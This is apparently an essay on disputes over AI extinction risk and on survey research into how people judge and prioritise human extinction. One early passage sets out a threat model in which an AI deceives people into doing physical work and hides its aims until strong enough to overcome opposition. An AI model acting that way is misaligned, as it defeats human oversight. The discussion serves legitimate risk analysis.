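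The aviation standard is hard to apply to AI because one in ten million is a risk per flight, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. The total risk permitted could differ many times over depending on whether the limit applies to each new model, each year or the whole development of the technology.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue against giving priority to the risk of extinction from AI. They accept that a superintelligent AI could cause extinction but think it extremely unlikely. They compare the demand for action to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God, because an infinite loss outweighs every ordinary concern at any probability above zero. They point out that societies don't set priorities this way. An asteroid could wipe us out too, yet governments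 spend relatively little on preventing a strike and concentrate on problems such as clean energy.

The asteroid example fits a modest version of Price's rule well. Spending on asteroids is relatively small but not zero, and a government can study them without colonising other planets. It takes a far lower probability to justify a research programme than to justify an expensive or harmful remedy. Price argues persuasively for taking extinction seriously, but the argument doesn't determine how much to spend or whether to pause AI for six months.

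His advice to work on present and future risks together is open to another of Richards and colleagues' objections, that governments pass only so many laws a year and people's attention is finite. Some precautions would also have drawbacks. For example, limits on the public release of AI models might keep dangerous systems out of circulation but could make it harder to prevent monopolies or scrutinise the technology.

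### Where they disagree about facts

Price's critics and defenders disagree most sharply about how likely extinction is. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who signed the pause letter, regards this as a core issue in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He agrees that if existential risk from AI were a "ghost story", as one critic called it, there would be a strong case for moving resources elsewhere. But he complains that critics rarely explain why they think the risk is negligible, though Richards and colleagues do.

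They argue that an AI would need humans to run its power plants, mines and chip factories until the whole economy was automated. Each major step towards automation, or towards autonomous weapons of mass destruction, would be a "checkpoint" at which people could see the danger and intervene. If they are right, the world can safely wait for clearer signs before making extinction a priority.

Häggström gives two reasons to doubt that the signs would come in time. An AI without robots could persuade or deceive people into doing physical work for it, and one that expected opposition might hide its aims until it was strong enough to overcome it. Richards and colleagues discuss manipulation but not this kind of concealment. They recommend teaching people to resist manipulation by AI, much as companies train staff to spot phishing emails.

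The Hugging Face break-in gives each side some support. Fortune describes widespread alarm inside and outside the labs. But OpenAI was slow to recognise the warning, connecting the intrusion to its own testing days after Hugging Face had detected and contained it.

Another factual dispute, over whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, is one that experiments can test.

### A forecast or a reason for precaution

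Commentators disagree partly about what the warnings mean. Lazar and colleagues asked whether the signatories of the extinction statement believed that existing AI systems "or their immediate successors might wipe us all out". If so, they wrote, the industry leaders who signed it should shut down their data centres at once. This challenge makes sense if the statement is a forecast that extinction is likely or close, but it is much weaker against a signatory who sees a 2% chance over several decades and wants governments to prepare.

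Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the statement, presented it more as a precaution. In the press release, he noted that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 and argued that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place". On this reading, a person could sign the statement without expecting extinction.

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone adopted the precautionary reading. Lazar and colleagues favour the precautionary principle and concrete steps against future risks, but don't want those risks to dominate the conversation. Richards and colleagues understand the case for precaution but reject the priority it would give to extinction. People who reason from precaution also disagree about the remedy. Koppel thought a 1% chance of extinction was enough to rule out building powerful AI at all, whereas Hendrycks's guardrails could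 be far less drastic.

The precautionary reading also limits what the public can learn from a list of eminent signatories. If Price is right that even a very small chance of extinction deserves serious attention, scientists with very different estimates of the risk all have good reason to sign.

A 2026 letter from employees of leading AI labs relied on this kind of ambiguity. It called for groundwork that would let governments and companies slow AI development later, rather than for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, says the letter won support partly because it didn't spell out the full scope of the existential threats, so people could sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks".

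## Whether people see extinction as worse than near-extinction

Most people think human extinction would be bad. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that 78% of 183 Americans called it bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that between 66% and 70% of respondents in two US surveys and one Chinese survey said extinction within 100 years would be bad. Fewer than 10% in each survey said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

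These answers don't show whether people think extinction is much worse than a catastrophe that leaves some survivors. If people don't think it is much worse, a warning that AI could kill everyone may sound to them much like a warning that it could kill most people.

### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to find the difference between peace and 99% dead greater than the difference between 99% and 100% dead. He thought the second difference was "very much greater", because only the second war would end human history.

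Parfit wrote that if the billion years or more that humanity might still have were a single day, everything since civilisation began would have taken a fraction of a second. He thought two different groups would agree with him that extinction would be far worse than near-extinction. Classical utilitarians would regret losing the happiness that future people could have had. The second group cares little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and moral progress, and would expect the highest achievements to come in future centuries.

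Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's prediction with slightly different outcomes:

- There is no catastrophe.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

The researchers dropped the word "peace" because of its pleasant associations, and left the cause of the catastrophe unnamed. They also lowered the death toll in the near-extinction outcome from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and near-extinction or the one between near-extinction and extinction. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

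That is a demanding standard. Let *N* be the world's population, *d* the badness of each death and *F* the badness of losing humanity's future. The first difference is then 0.8*Nd*, and the second is 0.2*Nd* + *F*. The second is greater only if

*F > 0.6Nd*

With 8 billion people alive, the first difference, between nobody dying and 80% dying, is greater than the second, between 80% dying and everyone dying, unless the lost future is worse than 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who thought the lost future was as bad as 4 billion deaths would consider extinction nearly twice as bad as near-extinction, yet would still choose the first difference as the greater one.

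### What people chose

The main study had 1,251 British participants, and a replication had 855 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned them to the basic (control) version or to one of four variations. They gave only the basic and "utopia" versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

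| Version | British | US | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control: 80% or 100% of people die | 23.5% | 18.8% | 36.9% | 85.7% |
| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44.3% | 34.6% | Not asked | Not asked |
| 80% or 100% of people become sterile | 46.6% | 28.8% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Control plus a reminder of long-term consequences | 50.3% | 39.5% | Not asked | Not asked |
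| Survivors recover and reach a utopia | 76.7% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 94.6% |

As Parfit predicted, most people found the first difference greater, including about three quarters of the British control group and four fifths of the American one. All four variations raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad, although the rise in the American sterility version could have been chance (p = 0.059). Some of the British test statistics in the paper don't match the counts beside them, but the differences in the counts are far too large to be chance.

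The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, 17% of the British control group and 12% of the American one. In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk about the research, Schubert (2018) attributed these answers to the usual noise in online surveys. That explanation is less convincing for the Oxford students, a third of whom gave another ranking in the control version. Some may have thought extinction better than a ruined world of bereaved survivors. If everyone in the control groups is counted, 24% of the students found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 19% of the British sample and 16% of the American one, so the students differed less from the other groups than the table suggests.

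### Why the variations changed people's answers

Schubert and colleagues designed the zebra version to weaken sympathy for the victims, which corresponds to a lower *d*. They expected people to still care whether the species survived, and they picked zebras because losing them would affect humans little. The result fits their explanation, but conservation campaigns have also taught people to think about animals as species, so participants may have cared both less about each death and more about the species' survival than they would have in the human version.

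In the sterility version, the victims are still human, but no one is killed. If everyone becomes sterile, humanity dies out, but people alive today can live out their lives. In Britain, this version doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. Together with the zebra result, this suggests that people in the control group were thinking mainly about the immediate victims.

In the reminder, the researchers instead asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and pointed out that humanity could recover and have a long future if some people survived but would have no future if everyone died. Participants could have worked this out themselves, so the researchers concluded that many in the control group had neglected the long term. But some people may have taken the reminder as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted. A version that stressed the victims' suffering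 would have been a useful comparison. When an audience member at his talk asked about one, Schubert said the team had not considered it.

The utopia version added the information that, even after a catastrophe that killed 80% of people, survivors would have a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. This raises *F*. In both countries, the share who found extinction uniquely bad was about 27 percentage points higher than with the reminder alone. People's beliefs about how good the future will be therefore seem to matter. In the survey of 183 Americans, too, those who expected a better future considered extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51).

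But the utopia version changed several things at once. It guaranteed recovery as well as happiness, and it emphasized the loss of "all of human knowledge and culture". Schubert called it "a very strong manipulation" and doubted that a milder version would persuade as many people. It is also unclear how pessimistic people are to begin with. Schubert said that participants in a preliminary study expected the future to be slightly worse than the present, but the 183 Americans averaged 4.48 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant about as good as today.

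### Specialists and reflective thinkers

Among people devoted to reducing existential risk, 24 of the 28 in the control group who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad, even though they weren't told the future would be a utopia. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may be a key reason why people take up the cause, but taking up the cause could also lead people to the judgement. The team recruited through social media groups on existential risk and the newsletter of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Parfit's argument is well known in those circles, so some participants had probably learned the answer there.

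Whatever the cause, the gap matters for public warnings. A specialist who says "extinction" is likely to mean a loss far greater than billions of deaths, but most listeners will think first of the deaths.

The researchers also gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well people resist the first answer that comes to mind. Higher scorers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. In the American sample, each extra point multiplied the odds by about 1.2, which would raise a 30% chance to about 34%. The paper gives 1.6 for the British sample, but this is probably a misprint for 1.16, the figure the coefficient beside it implies. The effect is small, and people who do well on such tests may differ in other ways, such as having heard the argument before.

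### Is the majority making a mistake?

A catastrophe that killed 80% of people would cause 6.4 billion deaths, and killing the remaining 1.6 billion would add only a quarter as many. Anyone who judges by deaths alone should therefore see a greater difference between no catastrophe and an 80% catastrophe than between an 80% catastrophe and extinction. Since this is also the common answer, that answer isn't scope insensitivity.

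The argument for calling this judgment a mistake is that people who make it have forgotten something they care about. The reminder contained nothing surprising, yet it roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues therefore doubt that the control group's answers reflect people's considered views. Coleman and colleagues found some support for this when they gave Americans a list of reasons why extinction might be bad. The loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die were among the reasons people endorsed most strongly. The list was also a prompt, but people probably wouldn't have endorsed the first two reasons so strongly if the future meant nothing to them.

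Even so, half of the British participants and 60% of the Americans chose the first difference after the reminder. Forgetfulness can't easily explain their answers, and several philosophers would defend them. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) applies contractualism to the question. Contractualism holds roughly that an act is wrong if it breaks a rule nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, extinction can be wrong because it causes existing people pain, death or psychological trauma, but not because millions of people would never be born or because civilisation would be lost.

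Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, separates "Going Extinct", the process in which people die, from "Being Extinct", the state that follows. For someone who cares only about the process, a catastrophe gets worse as the death toll rises, until the last person dies. For Parfit, the badness rises sharply at that point. Someone with person-affecting views, who thinks people who are never born lose nothing, can take the first position even after fully considering the long-term consequences.

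In a later talk, Parfit called person-affecting principles "deeply mistaken", given what our successors could achieve, but he conceded that they were not obviously false. If the philosopher who devised the comparison concedes this, a survey respondent who chooses the first difference isn't making an obvious error.

People can also share Parfit's values and disagree about the facts. Suppose that humanity has a probability *r* of recovering after 80% die, and otherwise loses its whole future. Near-extinction then carries part of the loss *F* as well, and the second difference is greater only if

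*(2r − 1)F > 0.6Nd*

If *r* is one half or less, the left side is zero or negative, so the second difference can't be greater, no matter how valuable the future would be. Someone who thinks that civilisation would probably never recover should therefore choose the first difference, however much they care about future generations. Schubert recognised that doubts about recovery could affect the answers, and the control version gave participants no information about recovery. The doubts would be even stronger if a hostile AI caused the catastrophe and remained in control afterwards.

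The length of the future is disputed too. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that common estimates of the value of preventing extinction are much too high, partly because they ignore the other risks humanity would still face. A shorter future shrinks *F*, but perhaps not by enough to justify the majority's answer. With a 10% chance of extinction every century, humanity could expect to last about 900 more years, which at today's birth rates means more than 100 billion future lives. For anyone who counts a life that never begins as equal to a life cut short, that is far above the threshold of 4.8 billion deaths.

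The reminder reduced the share of people who chose the first difference by about a third in Britain and a quarter in the United States, so neglect of the long term is part of the explanation, but probably not most of it. Schubert writes in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post named after the paper, that lay views on the subject may be "relatively unstable" because the questions are hard and most people have thought little about them.

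This instability complicates a political argument about who gets to define existential risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the field defines it by the loss of vast future value, and that this doesn't represent what most people care about. The control groups' answers support them. But most people in both countries agreed with Parfit when the researchers told them the future would be wonderful, so the public may disagree with specialists as much about how good the future will be as about what matters.

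### What people picture

The researchers specified an immediate catastrophe and its exact death toll. Public warnings rarely give these details, so listeners supply their own. Coleman and colleagues asked a sample of Americans what they had assumed when answering questions about extinction. Most had pictured a catastrophe that involved great suffering and killed every living human, but they were split roughly evenly over whether it would be sudden or gradual.

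People disagree more about what looser phrases mean, such as "the end of the world". Matthew Billet, a psychologist who studies beliefs about the end of the world, told the German broadcaster DW that some people use the phrase to mean human extinction. Others mean the collapse or transformation of civilisation, sometimes into a utopia, and others the physical destruction of the Earth.

No outside team appears to have repeated Schubert and colleagues' comparison, and Coleman and colleagues didn't ask about near-extinction. *The End of the World* describes a larger project at the Oregon Research Institute that may fill some of the gaps. From May 2025 to April 2028, the team is due to run nationally representative US surveys and experiments on both human extinction and lesser global catastrophes. It also plans focus groups and interviews, and will consider whether some people are indifferent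 to extinction or even welcome it. The team has not yet posted any results.

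## How likely extinction must be before people put it first

Someone can consider extinction terrible but, if it seems unlikely enough, still want governments to work on other problems first. Coleman and colleagues asked people how likely extinction was and how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked people to divide a budget among several extinction risks. Both teams studied extinction in general, not from AI specifically, so any conclusion about AI warnings is an inference from their results.

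### Estimates and required likelihoods

Coleman and colleagues ran five studies with 2,147 participants between July 2022 and March 2024. In one survey, 185 Americans estimated the chance of human extinction over the next 100 years, and in another, 143 Chinese participants estimated the chance for this century. Both groups also gave a required likelihood, the lowest chance of extinction this century at which preventing it should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general".

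| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 5% | 15% |
| Median required likelihood | 30% | 40% |
| Required likelihood higher than own estimate | 71.4% of people | 64.3% of people |

The Chinese medians are higher, but the samples were small and neither difference between the countries was statistically significant. The American estimate is close to the 6% that the median expert gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Such estimates can change a lot with the wording of the question, so the match may be partly luck. If the match is real, the public and the experts disagree less about how likely extinction is than about whether that probability is high enough to put it first. Coleman and colleagues note that many experts would put extinction first at probabilities far lower than 30%.

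Going by these answers, most Americans in the survey didn't think extinction was likely enough to come first. Yet 62.7% of them all agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. At least 34% of respondents must therefore have agreed even though they thought extinction was less likely than it would need to be to come first, which is a contradiction if they meant both answers literally. Many of them probably agreed because the question mentioned no competing problem. The 59% who agreed with the 2023 statement on AI didn't have to weigh the risk against a competing problem either.

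In March 2024 the researchers had another 251 Americans rank eight issues, from 1 for the most important to 8 for the least.

| Issue | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.32 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 |
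| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 |

Extinction ranked sixth, but people disagreed about it more than about any other issue. The standard deviation of its rank was 2.73, compared with about 2.3 if everyone had ranked it at random, so many people must have put it near the top or near the bottom.

People can rank the risk low and still want more done about it. The median American in the first survey thought that the world spent 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks and should spend 11%. Fatalism doesn't explain much of the low ranking either, since 92.4% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, though some of them may have thought it could do so only slightly.

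### From one city to the whole world

Coleman and colleagues suspected that people required such a high chance of extinction before making its prevention the top priority because they didn't appreciate how much larger extinction is than other disasters. In January 2023 they tested this on 1,000 Americans. One group first read about a risk that, if it happened, would certainly kill everyone in a city of one million people. This group gave the lowest chance at which reducing that risk should be society's top priority, then answered the same question about a risk to everyone in the world. The control group answered only the question about the world.

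The researchers adapted this method from fundraising. In *Unit Asking* (2013), the psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues first asked donors how much they would hypothetically give to help one person in a needy group, and then how much they would give to help the whole group. Asking about one person first greatly increased donations.

Suppose that someone would put the city first at a 30% chance of disaster. If only the number of deaths matters, the matching figure for a world of 8 billion people is easy to work out:

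- 0.30 × 1,000,000 = 300,000 expected deaths
- 300,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000375, or about 0.004%

That is a chance of roughly 1 in 27,000. By the same reasoning, requiring a 30% chance of extinction before putting it first looks very strange. The certain loss of the city would mean a million deaths, the same expected number as a 0.0125% chance of extinction. Anyone who counts only deaths and requires a higher chance of extinction than that shouldn't put the city first even if it is sure to be destroyed.

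The city question lowered the median required likelihood for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. That is a large effect for one extra question, but it only halved the answer, while the world has 8,000 times as many people as the city. Participants may simply have given a somewhat lower number the second time because the disaster was obviously worse. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (Maier, Caviola and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar pattern in four studies of donations. Asking about one person first raised donations, but people still didn't offer more for larger groups than for smaller ones. In a fifth study, which used contingent valuation instead of donations, people did respond to scale, whichever way the researchers asked.

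Next, participants said how they would divide limited resources between preventing extinction and each of five current issues: healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the control group averaged 0.54 and the group that had considered the city averaged 0.64. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). Coleman and colleagues conclude that people don't primarily set their priorities by comparing how likely extinction is with how likely it would need to be before they put it first.

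The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. The share of people who required a higher likelihood of extinction than they themselves estimated fell from 75.1% to 62.7%, so the city question moved only about 12 in every 100 people past their own threshold. If each of them had moved one point towards prioritising extinction and nobody else had moved, the average would have risen by 0.12. An experiment of this size would usually fail to detect a change that small. The result rules out a big shift in priorities, but not a modest one.

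### Reasons to reject the scaling

A sensible person might put a threat to a city first at a 30% chance but refuse to put extinction first at 0.004%. If a dam above a city has a 30% chance of failing, engineers can drain the reservoir, but a government told of a 0.004% chance of extinction may not know how to respond. A problem nobody can do much about is a poor candidate for top priority, however many lives are at stake. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have doubted that society could find effective measures. There can also be only one top priority. At a threshold of 0.004%, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI might all qualify, so the threshold alone wouldn't be enough to choose between them.

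Another reason, given in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, is that evidence about very improbable outcomes is often too coarse to support a definite probability. The paper argues that rounding down to zero is sometimes reasonable. Philosophers call a risk small enough to ignore "de minimis", and Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, develops a decision theory that allows people to ignore such risks. Lundgren and Stefánsson reject the idea in *Against the De Minimis Principle*. They argue that any threshold for ignoring risks will either require people to ignore things they shouldn't, such as a person's certain death, or be impossible for ordinary people with limited information to use.

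Even if it is sound to round very small chances down to zero, that can't justify requiring a 30% chance of extinction before putting it first. Rounding down might excuse someone who ignores a 0.004% chance, but the median American in the survey put the chance of extinction at 5%, which is too high to round to zero.

A moral objection comes closer to justifying the high figures. Each resident in the city example has a 30% chance of being killed, while a 0.004% chance of extinction gives each person on Earth only a 0.004% chance of being killed by it. The expected deaths are equal because many more people share the smaller risk. But some philosophers deny that many people's small claims can add up to outweigh one person's strong claim. If claims are compared one person at a time, each city resident's claim is 8,000 times as strong. On the simplest version of this view, the required likelihood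 of extinction should also be 30%, because each person's claim would then be as strong as a city resident's.

Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that on views of this kind, efforts to reduce catastrophic risk typically give people only extremely weak claims to assistance. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism Then AMF* applies similar reasoning to charity (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets). It concludes that a contractualist should favour the world's poorest people, because donors can be highly confident of helping them a lot. Someone who holds such a view could reasonably rank poverty and healthcare well above extinction.

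In its simplest form, though, the view gives a 30% risk to one person the same weight as a 30% risk to everyone alive, which many people would find hard to accept. Most of the participants also don't seem to have been reasoning this way. If they had been comparing individual claims, thinking about a city first shouldn't have changed their answers about the world, but the median fell by half.

### Training in expected value

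Perhaps people would give extinction higher priority if they knew how to weigh small chances against large losses. In March 2023, Coleman and colleagues gave some of a new group of 568 Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, teaching them to estimate how likely an event was and how much harm it would do, then multiply the two. In one example, safety preparations for an unlikely volcanic eruption were worth the cost because the eruption could kill thousands of people. The training seems to have worked, since 85.4% of trainees solved at least two of three practice problems. The researchers then told them to apply the method to questions about extinction.

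| | Control group | Trained group |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of extinction this century | 12% | 5% |
| Median required likelihood | 22% | 20% |
| Required likelihood higher than own estimate | 60.9% of people | 77.0% of people |
| Average priority, from −3 to +3 | −0.68 | −0.69 |

The training had no detectable effect on people's priorities or on how likely they said extinction must be to come first. But it lowered the median estimate of extinction's likelihood to 5%, from 12% in the control group. As a result, more people thought extinction wasn't likely enough to come first, the opposite of what the researchers expected. It isn't clear why the estimates fell. Trainees may have thought harder about a number that others gave on impulse, or practising on unlikely disasters may have brought small percentages to mind. Both American surveys also found a median of 5%, so the control group's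 12% may be the unusual figure.

Coleman and colleagues suggest several reasons why people's priorities did not change. People may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, may already have been reasoning in roughly this way, or may have fairly fixed priorities.

The control groups in the two experiments suggest that people's priorities may not be fixed. The January group averaged 0.54, slightly favouring preventing extinction, while the March group averaged −0.68, slightly favouring the current issues. Both groups came from the same recruitment website and considered the same five issues on the same scale. The gap between them is about 12 times the effect of the city question. The order of the questions might explain it. The January group had just read about a risk that would kill everyone and hadn't yet said how likely extinction was, whereas the March group had already estimated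 its likelihood. If such a difference can reverse the average answer, people's priorities may be easy to change by means other than improving their arithmetic.

These thresholds also suggest how people might respond to a warning about AI that includes a number. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote on X that he believed AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that there are no data behind such figures. But a listener who accepted 10% as the whole risk still wouldn't put extinction first if their threshold was the median 30%. However, participants set their thresholds for the whole century. A risk of 10% per decade would add up to 34% over four decades (1 − 0.9⁴), so the listener's response could depend on what they assume happens after the first ten years.

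Higher estimates might even make people less willing to pay for prevention. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches this conclusion with an economic model in which people who expect extinction become more impatient. Money spent on prevention brings benefits later, and people value those benefits less if humanity may not survive to receive them. People who care about their descendants can partly offset the risk of their own death by having children, but extinction would kill the children too. In the model, a higher risk of extinction therefore makes people at least as impatient as an equal rise in their own risk of dying would. The result is theoretical, and Coleman and colleagues' training experiment doesn't support it. The trained group gave much lower estimates but was no keener on prevention.

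### Dividing a budget among several risks

Governments that take extinction seriously have to decide which of its possible causes to spend money on. For ordinary losses, such as fires and burglaries, they can add up the expected damage, since a burglary costs the same whether or not there is also a fire. But extinction can happen only once, and humanity must survive every threat to avoid it. If the threats are independent, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each one. With a 90% chance of surviving one threat and an 80% chance of surviving another, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

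Elga and colleagues worked out the best way to spend a fixed budget in this situation. For each risk *i*, let *s* be the chance of surviving it without any spending, *v* the amount spent on it and *a* the increase in the chance of survival per unit of money. The overall chance of survival is

*S = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ)*

Since the chances of surviving each risk are multiplied together, the next dollar should go where it raises one of those chances by the largest proportion. That is the risk with the lowest ratio of survival chance to *a*, so money should go first to threats that are dangerous and cheap to reduce. Spending on that risk raises its ratio until it equals the next-lowest one. Further money should then be split between the two risks to keep their ratios equal.

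Suppose there are two risks, A and B, and a budget of $100 million. The chance of surviving is 20% for A and 40% for B, and every $10 million spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by 5 percentage points. With no spending, the chance of surviving both is 8%.

| Spent on A | Spent on B | Chance of surviving A | Chance of surviving B | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 million | 20% | 90% | 18% |
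| $50 million | $50 million | 45% | 65% | 29.25% |
| $70 million | $30 million | 55% | 55% | 30.25% |
| $100 million | $0 | 70% | 40% | 28% |

The best split is $70 million for A and $30 million for B. Someone who added the two chances would get 110% in every row and see no reason to prefer one split over another.

In the first experiment, 783 Americans played the director of an organisation that works to prevent extinction. In each of six problems, they divided $100 million among three unnamed risks. On average they spread the money too evenly compared with the best split, and they gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. They responded much better to how far the money would reduce each risk. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to both the participants' choices and the best ones. By that measure, people gave the chance of survival about a quarter of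 the weight it deserved, and the effect of the money about four fifths.

The results may somewhat exaggerate how evenly people spread their money across risks. The researchers compared the best split with participants' average allocation, which can look balanced even if some people put most of their money on one risk and others on another.

A second experiment presented the risks in two ways meant to make the task easier. One group of 797 people saw each risk as the chance of avoiding the disaster. Another 492 also saw how many times higher that chance would be if they spent the whole budget on that risk, which is the comparison that matters most. Neither version improved people's choices, and the multipliers seem to have confused many of those who saw them. In that version, 59% of recruits failed a check on whether they were following the task, compared with about a third in the other versions.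 The total of 2,072 participants includes only people who passed. Elga and colleagues suggest instead showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with how much it would reduce the total risk of extinction, but they didn't test this.

Earlier research found almost the opposite mistake. In *The Worst-First Heuristic*, Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022) ran nine experiments with 3,653 people on projects that succeed only if two separate things go right. If the chances are 20% and 40%, raising the lower one to 35% or the higher one to 70% gives the same overall chance of 14%. Participants preferred to improve the lower chance, even when the alternative was to raise the higher one to 74%, which is slightly better. Only the less attentive participants showed signs of favouring the larger increase in percentage points.

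Differences between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. Lewis and colleagues had people choose which of two chances to improve, which draws attention to the weaker one. Dividing money among three risks is harder, and an even split is a simple answer. Both sets of experiments suggest that people struggle with products of probabilities, but the results differ on whether people neglect the worst risk or fixate on it.

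The mistake hardly matters for people who think extinction is fairly unlikely. Elga agreed in an online discussion of the paper that a risk's starting level makes only a modest difference when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the first is worth only 10% more than an equal improvement to the second. The starting level matters much more to someone with a high P(doom). A person who sees a 50% chance of extinction from AI and a 1% chance from pandemics should value a percentage point off the AI risk about twice as much as one off the pandemic risk, because there is a 50% chance that AI would kill the people saved from the pandemic.

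## How the form of a question changes the public's answer

The median American in Coleman and colleagues' survey gave a 5% chance of human extinction in the next 100 years. The Forecasting Research Institute got the same figure from a public survey it ran alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. When it then asked the same group in a different way, the answer was hundreds of thousands of times lower.

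The 912 respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and US, according to Bridget Williams's summary of the tournament's results. They first gave each risk as a percentage. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed them ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give each risk as a "1-in-X" chance.

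| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, after the examples | Times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Some retellings give 1 in 30 million for extinction from any cause, but that is the figure for AI alone.

The public's percentages had looked much like the specialists' forecasts. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *#200*, Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, recalls wondering whether the tournament had been worth the trouble when the institute could have asked random people on the internet. The follow-up makes that resemblance less meaningful, because people without a settled view may pick a small round percentage that happens to match an expert's.

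### Odds or examples

In the follow-up, people saw examples of rare events before answering, and they gave odds instead of a percentage. Either change could have lowered their answers.

The format could matter because few people think of typing a percentage far below 1. A respondent would have to enter 0.0000067 to express 1 in 15 million as a percentage. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that people are used to seeing percentages for events like elections, where most figures fall between 5% and 95%, and odds for events like lotteries. The reader said a 0.1% chance sounded low but a 1 in 1,000 chance sounded high.

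According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a 5% chance as less risky than "1 in 20 people". Someone who wants to convey mild worry might therefore choose smaller odds than the equivalent percentage. But it's hard to believe that this effect alone would lower an estimate by a factor of 750,000.

The examples could have anchored people's answers, meaning that people gave numbers close to one they had just seen. The median of 1 in 15 million is close to the newborn's 1 in 10 million. When the institute later removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained, according to 80,000 Hours. Karger thinks these people might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they only meant "very low", the number they gave depended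 largely on which examples were on the list.

The order of the questions may have contributed too. People gave percentages before they saw the list, and some may have taken the list as a hint that their earlier answers were too high.

An experiment with four randomly assigned groups could separate the effects of format and examples. Two groups would give percentages and two would give odds, and one group of each kind would see examples of rare events first. Another reader of the announcement proposed a shorter version, in which one group sees percentages as small as 0.00001% and another sees odds no longer than 1 in 100. The percentage group should give lower estimates if the rare examples have the larger effect, and the odds group should if the odds format does.

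Even that experiment wouldn't show which answers are closer to the truth. Researchers can check estimates of ordinary risks against data. In the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The right answer is about 1 in 50,000. Hearing about another rare event improved the estimate, but one person's guess proves little, and researchers have no comparable data on human extinction.

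The institute has been studying the problem since the tournament (the XPT). Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people often treat a tiny chance as zero but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. A survey question about extinction could therefore inflate the probability it is meant to measure. Morris describes plans to test whether skilled forecasters can compare very small probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the answer. Karger later reported early results from an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov with a few hundred people. The results suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts of rare events, but Karger wasn't sure the finding would hold up.

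### Naming, choosing and rating

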